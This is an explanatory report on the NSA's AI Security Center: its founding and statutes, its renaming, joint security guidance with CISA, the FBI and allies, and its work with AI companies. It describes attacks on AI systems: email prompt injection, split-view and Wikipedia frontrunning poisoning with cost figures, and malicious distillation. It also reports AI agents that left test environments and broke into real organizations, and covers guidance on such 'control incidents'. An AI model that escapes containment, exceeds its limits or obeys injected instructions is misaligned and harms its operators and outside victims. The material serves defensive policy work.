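# How the NSA's AI Security Center Works with US Agencies, Allies and AI Companies

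## What the center is and where it sits in the NSA

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is the part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that works to protect American artificial intelligence from foreign theft, sabotage and manipulation. The agency's director announced it in September 2023, Congress wrote it into law in December 2024, and the agency renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center in autumn 2026. The center does much of its public work with others, writing security guidance with other US agencies and allied governments and dealing with AI companies and military contractors. The NSA also takes part in the government's testing of AI models, though it is often unclear how much of that work the center does.

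Most of the detail is secret, so outsiders rely on statutes, speeches, press releases, published guidance and news stories based on anonymous officials. These sources are not equally strong evidence. For example, a statute establishes what Congress ordered, while a press release gives the agency's own account of what it did. Many of the sources also mention only the NSA, which is far larger than the center, so the actions they describe may not be the center's.

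### Two jobs in one agency

The NSA is part of the Defense Department and has two jobs, which it groups under the term cryptology (NSA, 2026). One is signals intelligence, which means collecting and analyzing foreign communications and other electronic signals. The other is cybersecurity, above all for National Security Systems, the government computer systems that are classified or serve military and intelligence purposes. The NSA's director also heads US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* pointed out that this puts one person in charge of cyber defense, cyber offense and signals intelligence.

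The case for putting AI security in such an agency is that foreign intelligence may reveal threats a company cannot see from its own network. A company that trains AI models can see logins, downloads and strange queries to its models, but it usually cannot tell who is responsible, what those people will try next, or whether they have already broken into a supplier. An agency that intercepts foreign communications might pick up an order to steal a model before anyone touches the company's servers. Its cybersecurity staff could then issue a warning or recommend a fix.

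The advantage is limited because the NSA cannot see the company's machines as the company can. It needs the company's cooperation to match a foreign plan to a break-in on those machines. A warning also helps only if the agency will declassify enough of it or if someone at the company holds a security clearance. Outsiders cannot check how often the arrangement works.

### The founding and the mission

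Gen. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024, announced the center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023. The NSA had just finished a study that, according to Breaking Defense, found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in US and allied AI systems and that the agency needed to focus on the problem. The center was to consolidate all of the NSA's existing AI security efforts.

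Nakasone said the center would draw on foreign intelligence about threats to AI and help develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. It would also promote the secure development and adoption of AI in National Security Systems and in the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the US military. The NSA's web page for the center describes a broader mission, to "defend the Nation's AI through Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, academia, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. That mission would cover a chatbot maker with no military customers, which falls outside the end goal Nakasone named. He did promise, however, that the center would help industry understand the threats to its intellectual property.

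He placed the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), the part of the NSA that works with companies and other outside partners. His stated reason was that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The placement was also practical because private companies build most of the AI that the center hopes to protect, and the NSA already worked with private companies through the CCC.

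Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Each verb covers a different failure:

- **Learning:** an attacker slips mislabeled pictures into the training data of a system that identifies vehicles, and the system learns to take a certain tank for a truck.
- **Doing:** an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email obeys it and forwards confidential files.
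- **Revealing:** someone questions a model again and again until it reproduces passages from the sensitive documents in its training data.

The phrase doesn't fit theft well, since a model that a spy has copied from a server may not have learned, done or revealed anything wrong. Nakasone added that foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities, and Congress later made protecting against theft a separate duty. Meanwhile, "doing" the wrong thing has come to cover more. In October 2026 the center joined in issuing guidance on AI agents that take significant actions their user didn't intend, which can happen without an attacker.

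### The partners

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It works with many organizations that have no dealings with the military, but it does not intercept foreign communications. The FBI investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States. Unlike the NSA, it can obtain search warrants and make arrests, but it does not collect signals worldwide as the NSA does.

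Abroad, the center works mainly with the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Each agency is part of its country's signals intelligence service, so these agencies resemble the NSA more than CISA does. They serve their own governments and publics and have no authority over American National Security Systems.

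The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It evaluates AI models in cooperation with their developers and writes voluntary guidance for industry. It does not collect intelligence or oversee classified systems.

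The center also partners with AI developers and military contractors. These companies own the models and server logs and employ most of the engineering talent, but they depend on the government to learn what foreign intelligence services are planning.

### The military's AI office

The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to promote AI in the military and put it into use. Fielding an AI system is a different task from securing it. Suppose the Air Force wants a model that reads maintenance records and predicts which aircraft will need parts. To field it, someone has to find a supplier, connect the records, check that the predictions are good enough and train the crews. To secure it, someone has to ask who could tamper with the records, whether the supplier's software hides malicious code, and what a foreign service could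 learn about the fleet's readiness by querying the model. A model can do very well on the first task and badly on the second. The two tasks also conflict over timing, since security checks slow down delivery.

The statutes that define the center do not mention the CDAO. They give the center the job of promoting secure AI practices among managers of National Security Systems, which covers military AI on classified networks. Congress addressed the Defense Department's own AI security in a separate provision. The summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, describes a standard security policy for the department's AI and a comprehensive report due by August 31, 2026. The summary does not name a role for the CDAO or the NSA.

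One documented link between the CDAO and the center is through the NSA, the center's parent agency. In November 2024, AISI announced an interagency taskforce on AI testing for national security and listed both the CDAO and the NSA as members. Their shared membership is not evidence of a joint project between the CDAO and the center.

### The center in law

Congress gave the center a legal basis in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, part of that year's defense authorization act. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's published text, Section 6504 ordered the NSA's director to establish the center within the CCC in 90 days. The center had by then existed for more than a year, so the law mainly made it harder to abolish. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) noted that the center had already started on both duties Congress assigned it.

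The first duty is to develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". The act defines this as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. The second is to promote secure ways of adopting AI among military suppliers and managers of National Security Systems. A catch-all clause adds any other function the director considers appropriate. The section does not let the center inspect companies or compel them to follow its advice.

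The director may not close the center before December 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, he must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining why.

A year later Congress added the duty on theft. Section 6601 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires guidance to defend AI from theft by nation-state adversaries. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the director must identify three things:

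- weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that expose it to theft or sabotage by a foreign state
- points in the supply chain or the development of a product where access would help an adversary to advance its own AI or to compromise American systems
- strategies for protecting AI, detecting attacks and recovering from them

The director may work with other agencies, researchers and companies on this, but only if they volunteer, and may supply computing resources for it. The section requires publication but sets no deadline. It also lets the director choose between classified and unclassified versions, so the NSA could meet the requirement without releasing anything to the public.

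Some senators have wanted the center to do more. AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) summarizes the 2024 Senate version of the center's founding provision, which included a test bed for outside researchers and coordination with NIST. The enacted text included neither. The test bed returned in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported on May 20, 2026. Researchers could use it to examine companies' proprietary models before release, with the companies' consent. Some of the bill's language looks recycled, because it tells the director to use resources from a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The bill would also have the center run a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI companies that serve the military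 or the intelligence agencies.

### The new name

The NSA renamed its AI Security Center in autumn 2026, very probably because of an order Trump signed on September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", or SI. A presidential memorandum in June had still referred to the AI Security Center. At about the time of the order, the website menu beside an NSA (2026) announcement on quantum-resistant encryption still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. By October 20, about three weeks after the order, an NSA press release and its menu both used the new name, though the release does not explain it.

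Superintelligence ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains. In federal documents it now means AI of any kind, so the center's new name does not signal a narrower interest in machines that surpass people. A week before the order, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the president's new usage as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on November 28. In early December, Giella found that the definition was still causing confusion and that some agencies were still writing "AI".

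Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged. If so, the center's old name, which includes "Artificial Intelligence", remains in statute until Congress amends the law.

### The 2026 reorganization

The center's place within the NSA is uncertain. In September 2026 anonymous sources described a plan to replace the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that the director, Gen. Joshua Rudd, had told the workforce about the plan earlier that month and had started a 30-day clock. A former official expected the new centers to be fully operational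 by January. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the work would start in October. The NSA did not respond to Matishak's request for comment.

The AI mission center in this plan is a different body from the AI Security Center, despite the similar name. The sources did not say whether one would absorb the other, and Matishak reported that the future of the CCC was unclear. Officials told him that Rudd and his deputy knew the speed of the change would "break things". Nakasone, who now sits on the board of OpenAI, called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

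The best public evidence of what happened next is the NSA's website. On October 20, after the 30 days had run out, its menu still listed the CCC, with the renamed center beneath it. The CCC was still there in December, when the NSA posted a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber director's office. So the CCC seems to have survived, at least as the agency's public face. But a menu is weak evidence of the reporting structure, and the CCC may now report to the cybersecurity mission center, the AI mission center, or neither.

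The law limits Rudd's choices somewhat. Section 6504 puts the center within the CCC, so moving it into the AI mission center would arguably conflict with the statute unless Congress amended it. The section's three-year protection covers only the center, not the rest of the CCC.

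## Joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and allied cyber agencies

The center's most visible work is a series of public guides to AI security, which it issues jointly with other US agencies and allied governments. It signed the latest in October 2026, during the NSA's reorganization.

### How a joint guide is made

Usually one agency leads the work and the others add their seals to the finished text, which the NSA calls co-sealing. Outsiders can see little of the drafting. When the NSA (2025) announced its guide to AI data security, it listed six agencies, including itself, as co-sealers, and the guide lists the same six as authors. Neither label shows who wrote which page, or whether a partner redrafted a chapter or only approved it.

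The NSA writes mainly for operators of National Security Systems and for military suppliers. When it announced the first guide, the NSA (2024) said the advice would also suit anyone bringing AI into a managed computing environment, especially one that attackers are likely to target.

The guidance is voluntary. The NSA "encouraged" readers to adopt the data guide in 2025 and "strongly" encouraged them to adopt the incident guide in 2026. The data guide comes "as is", without any warranty. Its advice can still become binding through a contract. The guide tells organizations to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts for AI products, and if an aircraft maker writes one of the recommended measures into a contract, its supplier has to comply.

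### What each partner adds

CISA connects the guides to advice that civilian organizations may already use. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) links many of its measures to a set of minimum protections that CISA and NIST recommend to every organization, so a hospital working through that list can see where an AI measure fits. CISA also announces the guides, as it did with its *AI Data Security*, so they can reach readers who have no reason to follow the NSA. CISA takes incident reports around the clock as well.

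The FBI's field offices also take reports, which can start a criminal investigation. The website of the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center hosts copies of the two guides that the AI Security Center led. The 2024 guide directs American victims of an attack to CISA and the FBI, and lists NSA contacts for feedback, general inquiries and requests from defense contractors.

Allied agencies distribute the guides in their own countries and give readers there a place to report incidents. The cyber center of the Australian Signals Directorate, ASD's ACSC (2025), released the data guide on May 23, 2025, for government, large organizations and infrastructure operators. Allies also contribute to the guides' content. The 2024 guide expands on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British agency and others published the year before, and on an Australian publication about using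 AI. Its advice on isolating a model in a restricted part of the network cites a Canadian standard.

An agency's seal on a guide is evidence that the agency endorsed the text, but not that the agencies pooled intelligence to write it. The guides mostly cite open sources. The 2024 guide cites public government documents, industry frameworks and academic papers, and the data guide takes its cost figures from research that industry professionals did in 2023. The Five Eyes governments share intelligence through other channels. Neither of the guides the center led reports a joint operation, such as the FBI seizing a server that the NSA had traced to a foreign hacking group.

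### AI that another organization built (April 2024)

A precursor to the series appeared in November 2023, two months after Nakasone announced the center, when the NSA joined its British counterpart, CISA and others in releasing the *Guidelines* on developing secure AI. The notice credits the NSA but does not mention the center.

The center's own first release, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, followed on April 15, 2024. The center led the work, and CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of the other four Five Eyes countries signed the document. It covers organizations that install an AI system someone else developed and run it on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not apply to an office whose staff only use a chatbot on another company's servers.

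The guide covers attackers who steal data or the model itself, or who take over a working AI system and use it for other purposes. These attackers may combine ordinary hacking with techniques that work only on AI, so much of the advice is ordinary computer security, such as installing patches, encrypting data and requiring more than a password to log in.

For AI systems specifically, the guide advises treating a model from outside the organization as software that may contain malicious code. Staff should inspect and scan it in a separate, secure zone before it reaches the main network. They should also require the developer to supply a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how. Once the system is running, they should log its inputs and outputs and watch for rapid or repetitive queries, which may come from an automated attack. They should fully evaluate every new version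 of the model before putting it into service, and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked.

The guide gives special attention to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies the weights gets the benefit of the computing power, data and engineering that went into them. The guide recommends keeping the weights in an isolated store and requiring two people to act together to access them. It also recommends that the system's interfaces return only the data a task needs, which makes it harder to reconstruct private information from the answers.

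The NSA said at the time that the center planned a series of guides with its partners on topics including data security, content authenticity, model testing, and incident response. The center led the work on the data security guide a year later and co-wrote the incident response guide in 2026.

### Training data (May 2025)

The center also led the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA, the FBI and the agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed it. Canada's agency did not, though it had signed the year before, and the NSA gave no reason in its announcement. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since an agency may run out of time to review a draft.

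The guide deals with three dangers: bad material arriving through the data supply chain, deliberate tampering, and drift, in which the world changes until a model's training data no longer resembles what it meets in use. Its ten general practices are:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
2. Check that data has not changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign each revision digitally.
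4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

The guide's best example of tampering is "split-view poisoning". Developers train some image models on huge public datasets such as COYO-700M. These datasets list links to pictures on other people's websites, so their curators do not control the pictures. Suppose one link, captioned "stop sign", leads to a photograph of a stop sign on a hobbyist's site. If the hobbyist lets the site's domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and put a picture of a speed limit sign at the same address. The next developer who downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption, and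 the model starts to learn that a speed limit sign means stop. The attack is called "split-view" because the curator and the developer see different pictures at the same link.

One wrong picture would have little effect, so the attacker buys many expired domains. This doesn't require the budget of a foreign intelligence service. According to the guide, roughly $1,000 in many cases buys enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively. For COYO-700M, the price can be as low as $60.

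The main defense is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file, even to a single pixel, produces a different code in practice. The curator computes the hash of the original stop sign photograph and stores it beside the link. When the developer's software later downloads the speed limit sign, it computes that picture's hash, finds that it doesn't match the stored one and discards the picture. The attacker cannot realistically design a false picture that produces the original code. The guide also recommends that curators periodically download the files at their own links and remove or flag any that have changed.

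This check catches only changes made after the curator listed the picture, so a picture that was wrong from the start still passes. It also rejects harmless changes, as when a website shrinks its photographs to load faster, so developers lose some good data. And it needs an original to compare with, which the guide says doesn't exist for data gathered by automatically crawling the web. For such data, the guide suggests trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. It advises organizations that can't do the necessary checking not to use crawled data for now.

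Hashes do not protect against "frontrunning", another attack described in the guide. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert false statements just before the copying starts, so the copy preserves them even if volunteers correct the live page an hour later. Attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, according to an estimate in the research behind the guide. The guide recommends copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them, though it notes that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

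The guide is less convincing on how to tell an attack from drift. According to the guide, a slow decline in a model's accuracy probably means drift, while a sudden one more likely means tampering. That seems a reasonable first guess, but an attacker could make changes slowly enough to pass for drift.

### Industrial equipment and the Five Eyes statement (December 2025 to June 2026)

On December 3, 2025, the NSA joined CISA, the Australian agency and others in releasing *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and assembly lines. AI errors there can be more dangerous than in an office, because a model that misjudges the pressure in a pipeline could cause an accident before anyone notices. The NSA's wording suggests that CISA and the Australians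 led the work, which would fit CISA's role with infrastructure operators. The NSA's short notice lists the NSA as a participant but does not mention the AI Security Center.

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement on June 22, 2026. They described themselves as "united in our call to action", warned that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk" and said they had to act swiftly to remain ahead. Cyber risk is broader than the center's subject because it includes the use of AI to attack ordinary computers as well as attacks on AI systems. The statement is evidence of agreement among the agencies' leaders, but not of what the center was doing with its allied counterparts.

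### Incidents caused by AI agents (October 2026)

The newest guide deals with harm that may involve no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guide followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into the systems of real organizations.

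NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, the renamed CAISI), the NSA's center and CISA wrote the guide. It names neither the FBI nor any ally, although the NSA announcement four days later added "and others" without explanation. It is hard to tell who led. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) credited NIST and CISA "in collaboration with" the NSA's center, while CyberScoop, which published Johnson's article, described CISA and the NSA as the leaders. The NSA's center was probably a co-author rather than the lead, because the guide lists CAISSI first and the NSA said only that its center "joins" the others.

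The guide defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits may define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, and they may be explicit or implied. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. For example, if a company asks an agent to test a copy of its payroll software and the agent, unprompted, makes payments from the real accounts, that is a control incident. It would not be one if the agent was obeying a command that a hacker had hidden in a file.

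A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking or hurt anyone outside the company. The guide's other examples include unauthorized contact with outsiders and unauthorized movement of physical machinery. The guide also calls on companies to pay attention to near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't.

The ten practices fall into five stages:

- Preparation: (1) build technical controls and (2) get the organization and its staff ready. An agent should have only the access its task requires, and operators need a fast way to stop it. Companies should also run drills, agree on a scale of severity and bring in outside auditors.
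- Detection: (3) monitor for unexpected activity and (4) test and protect the monitoring systems themselves.
- Response: (5) collect, keep and analyze evidence, and (6) limit the damage and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recovery: (7) check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
- Reporting: (8) coordinate with those affected, (9) notify the government and (10) share information with the public.

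Johnson called the guidance the federal government's most detailed on cybersecurity for the closed environments where companies test models. He also noted that it calls for senior executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

More guidance may follow. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents, which the October guide draws on.

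### Uptake and criticism

Organizations do not have to report whether they follow a guide, so the evidence that they use it is indirect and rather thin. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarized the data guide within weeks in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guide therefore reached at least some of the people who advise companies, but a summary isn't evidence that any company changed what it does.

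The October guide cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor the models under test. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading companies were doing almost exactly that because the systems produce too much data for people to read. His testimony came before the guide, so it can't show that anyone ignored the recommendation, but it does suggest that companies had far to go and would find the recommendation difficult to follow.

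CPO Magazine judged part of the data guide's supply-chain advice practical for small, single-purpose AI but not for the volume of data that large language models need. The agencies largely concede this. The data guide calls filtering bad training data "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe exact methods while research continues. The 2024 guide also tells readers to adapt its measures to their own circumstances, and the 2026 guide expects new technical solutions to change the details.

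That is a fair defense of general advice, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody enforces the advice. Two days before the October guide appeared, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing. The guide recommends outside auditors but leaves the choice to each company. Parnes (2026) argued in a December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guide leaves victims "dangerously exposed". It does tell companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the guide is voluntary, so a business that an AI agent has broken into cannot use it to make the agent's developer do either.

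### CISA's capacity in 2026

A few specialists at CISA can review a draft of joint guidance, but helping a water utility apply it takes staff and services, and CISA was cutting back. Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reported that the agency would roll back services that support critical infrastructure. CISA still co-wrote the October guide and joined the NSA's December warning about cryptography. The cuts probably matter more for smaller operators, which have fewer experts of their own.

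CISA also seems to have lost influence in Washington. In early October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. This work overlaps heavily with CISA's, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found the agency "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

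CISA's long-planned reporting rule is also late. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed earlier delays partly to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. CISA missed the September target, and the rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Even a final rule might miss many control incidents, since an agent can exceed its limits inside an AI company without causing a cyber incident at a power plant or hospital.

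*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new guidance to CISA staff on what senior officials need to know. The guidance covers major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond, so the agency's managers appear to be monitoring its limits.

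## Work with AI companies and defense contractors

Anyone can download the joint guides, but the NSA also helps some companies directly, mainly through the CCC. Military contractors can get free security services. The NSA has also sought closer partnerships with a few leading AI companies. According to anonymous sources, by late 2026 it was asking some of them to stop a line of research.

### Free services for contractors

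A company qualifies for the free services if it has a contract with the Defense Department or access to the department's non-public information. The second condition covers small firms further down the supply chain. For example, a machine shop that makes brackets for an aircraft manufacturer may have no contract with the department, but it qualifies if it has the department's unpublished drawings. A chatbot maker with neither a contract nor access to such information doesn't qualify.

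Contractors enroll through the agency's website. On its page for the CCC, the NSA lists four services:

- Protective DNS stops employees from reaching malicious sites. When someone clicks a link, the computer first looks up the numerical address behind the site's name. If the service recognizes the name as malicious, it blocks the connection.
- Attack surface management looks at the company's internet-facing machines as an attacker would. It might find a forgotten server running old software, which the company can then fix.
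- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company some of what the NSA knows about its adversaries.
- Continuous autonomous penetration testing runs automated attacks against the company's internal network, and the company receives advice tailored to the results.

A company has to expose some of its information to use these services. A DNS service must receive the names of the sites that employees try to visit, and a penetration test has to run inside the network. A scan of internet-facing machines exposes less, since any outsider can already see them. The NSA's page does not explain how the agency stores this information or what protects a company's trade secrets, so a contractor would have to look for those protections in the terms it signs.

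Companies can also help the NSA understand an attack. The Washington Times (2024) reported an example that Jami Wise, deputy chief of the agency's China Strategy Center, gave at a conference in September 2024. The NSA knew hackers were targeting a feature of a CCC partner's product. It bought one of the devices for its experts to examine while working with four industry partners to limit the threat.

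By September 2024, roughly four years after its launch, the CCC had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies. That figure doesn't measure how much any one company shared or received.

Kristina Walter, who had taken over the CCC that June, told the newspaper that its work with companies played no part in American offensive cyber operations. Outsiders can't verify this. They have reason to ask because the NSA both defends networks and spies on them, so it could help repair a flaw in a widely used device or use the flaw to get into a foreign network. Walter also rejected the idea that working with the NSA makes a company a target. She said foreign hackers were going after these companies anyway because they matter to the economy and the military.

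### Partnerships with leading AI companies

In the same interview, Walter described a different approach to AI companies, in which her team was forming a small number of partnerships with the "big frontier companies" that had the most effect on national security. The effort was part of the AI Security Center, so this is one of the few public accounts that connect the center itself to AI developers.

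The NSA would tell the companies what it knew about foreign states that were attacking AI or using it maliciously, and the companies would disrupt the activity. For example, if the agency learned that a foreign hacking group was using a chatbot to write convincing emails to defense engineers, it could give the chatbot's developer details that would help find the group's accounts. The developer could then close them and look for other accounts used in the same way.

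Walter would not name the companies. Nakasone had recently joined OpenAI's board, but Walter said her team had not dealt with him "in his capacity on the board". She accepted a comparison of the new partnerships to the NSA's closer cooperation with the CIA after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

She also said the team planned to publish security advisories jointly with AI companies. The three guides that the center has led or co-written list government agencies as their authors, so it is hard to tell what part companies have played in its public work. In June 2026, the White House ordered the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with AI companies.

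### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. Section 4(c) gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center", 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The reference to the center follows the NSA director's title, so it probably applies only to the NSA's share of the work. The Energy Department, for instance, could presumably form a partnership without the center.

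The section singles out one danger, malicious distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer may legitimately do this to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. In malicious distillation, a rival opens thousands of accounts with an AI company, sends millions of questions, and trains its own model on the replies. The copy is imperfect, but the rival gets much of the original's benefit without paying for the research.

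Distillation is hard to stop because the attacker uses the product much as a customer does. Securing the model's weights, which the center recommended in 2024, doesn't help because the attacker never accesses them. The company has to notice that accounts with different names and payment cards belong to one operation. It can look for similar questions arriving in bulk, and foreign intelligence might show which firm is behind the accounts. Tighter limits on use would also slow the attacker down, but they would restrict honest customers too.

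The memorandum lists six activities the partnerships may include, but requires none of them. Agencies may share threat intelligence, as Walter had described, and hold joint red-team exercises, in which specialists play the attacker. For example, a government team might imitate the methods of a particular foreign intelligence service and try to reach a company's model weights while the company's staff try to detect it. This would test the company against a more realistic opponent than it could easily invent itself.

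Government help with vetting staff is more delicate. An AI company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for contact with a foreign spy service. A warning could keep a spy away from the company's most valuable files, but it could also leave an innocent engineer without a job because of evidence that neither the engineer nor the employer is allowed to see. The memorandum does not specify what the agencies may tell an employer or how an applicant could contest it.

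Agencies may also support joint security research that companies can't undertake alone, and may help to protect data centers against hackers and physical intruders. They may also offer technical support like that given to military suppliers. This support could matter most to an AI company with no military business, because it would give it access to the kind of help that the CCC's free services provide only to contractors.

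The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to announce the partnerships or name the companies, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the agencies could have met the deadline without telling the public. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were working closely with the government on cryptography. This is weak evidence that the agencies carried out section 4(c), because the companies' talks with the government began in the summer and neither company has linked the talks to the memorandum.

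### The contract rule and Anthropic

The memorandum that calls for willing partners also restricts which companies national security agencies can work with. Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The rule extends to subcontractors. One of the memorandum's policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

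The memorandum names no company, but the rule is obviously aimed at Anthropic. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model authorized for classified networks. In February 2026, the company questioned Claude's reported use in planning combat operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration then canceled Anthropic's federal contracts, calling it a "supply chain risk", and began moving to other companies' models. Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

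In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz trace the conflict to the contract. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance.

A military that plans operations around a model can't easily accept a supplier's veto over its use, particularly during a war. But "all lawful purposes" leaves a lot to whoever interprets the law, and a company may not want to rely on the executive branch's interpretation when the subject is surveillance of Americans. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once it is in use, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the limits. Michael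 Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

The NSA's own use of AI shows how hard the rule is to apply. In June, Breaking Defense reported that the agency was using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, despite the dispute. The article does not mention the AI Security Center, so another part of the NSA may have been using the model.

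The memorandum lets agency heads grant waivers of up to a year, each of which they must report to the White House within 30 days. Acceptable reasons include urgent operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. A company could therefore lose most of its federal business and still work with the NSA on security. Partnerships under section 4(c) might not need a waiver, because the contract rule covers contracts and a voluntary exchange of information need not involve a contract.

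That makes the policy workable in principle, but a company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to show its weaknesses to a government that is trying to drop it as a supplier. Much will depend on the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government clearly wanted to be able to remove contractors more easily, and that she was waiting to see the clause that would allow this. She saw the memorandum more as a response to the government's dependence on single suppliers than as something to use in the Anthropic lawsuits.

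### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic continued to deal with the NSA after the memorandum, and on a very sensitive subject, encryption. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a common method, the calculation is multiplication. A computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to work back from the product to the primes by any publicly known method. Someone who found a fast enough method could read messages or forge signatures that rely on RSA.

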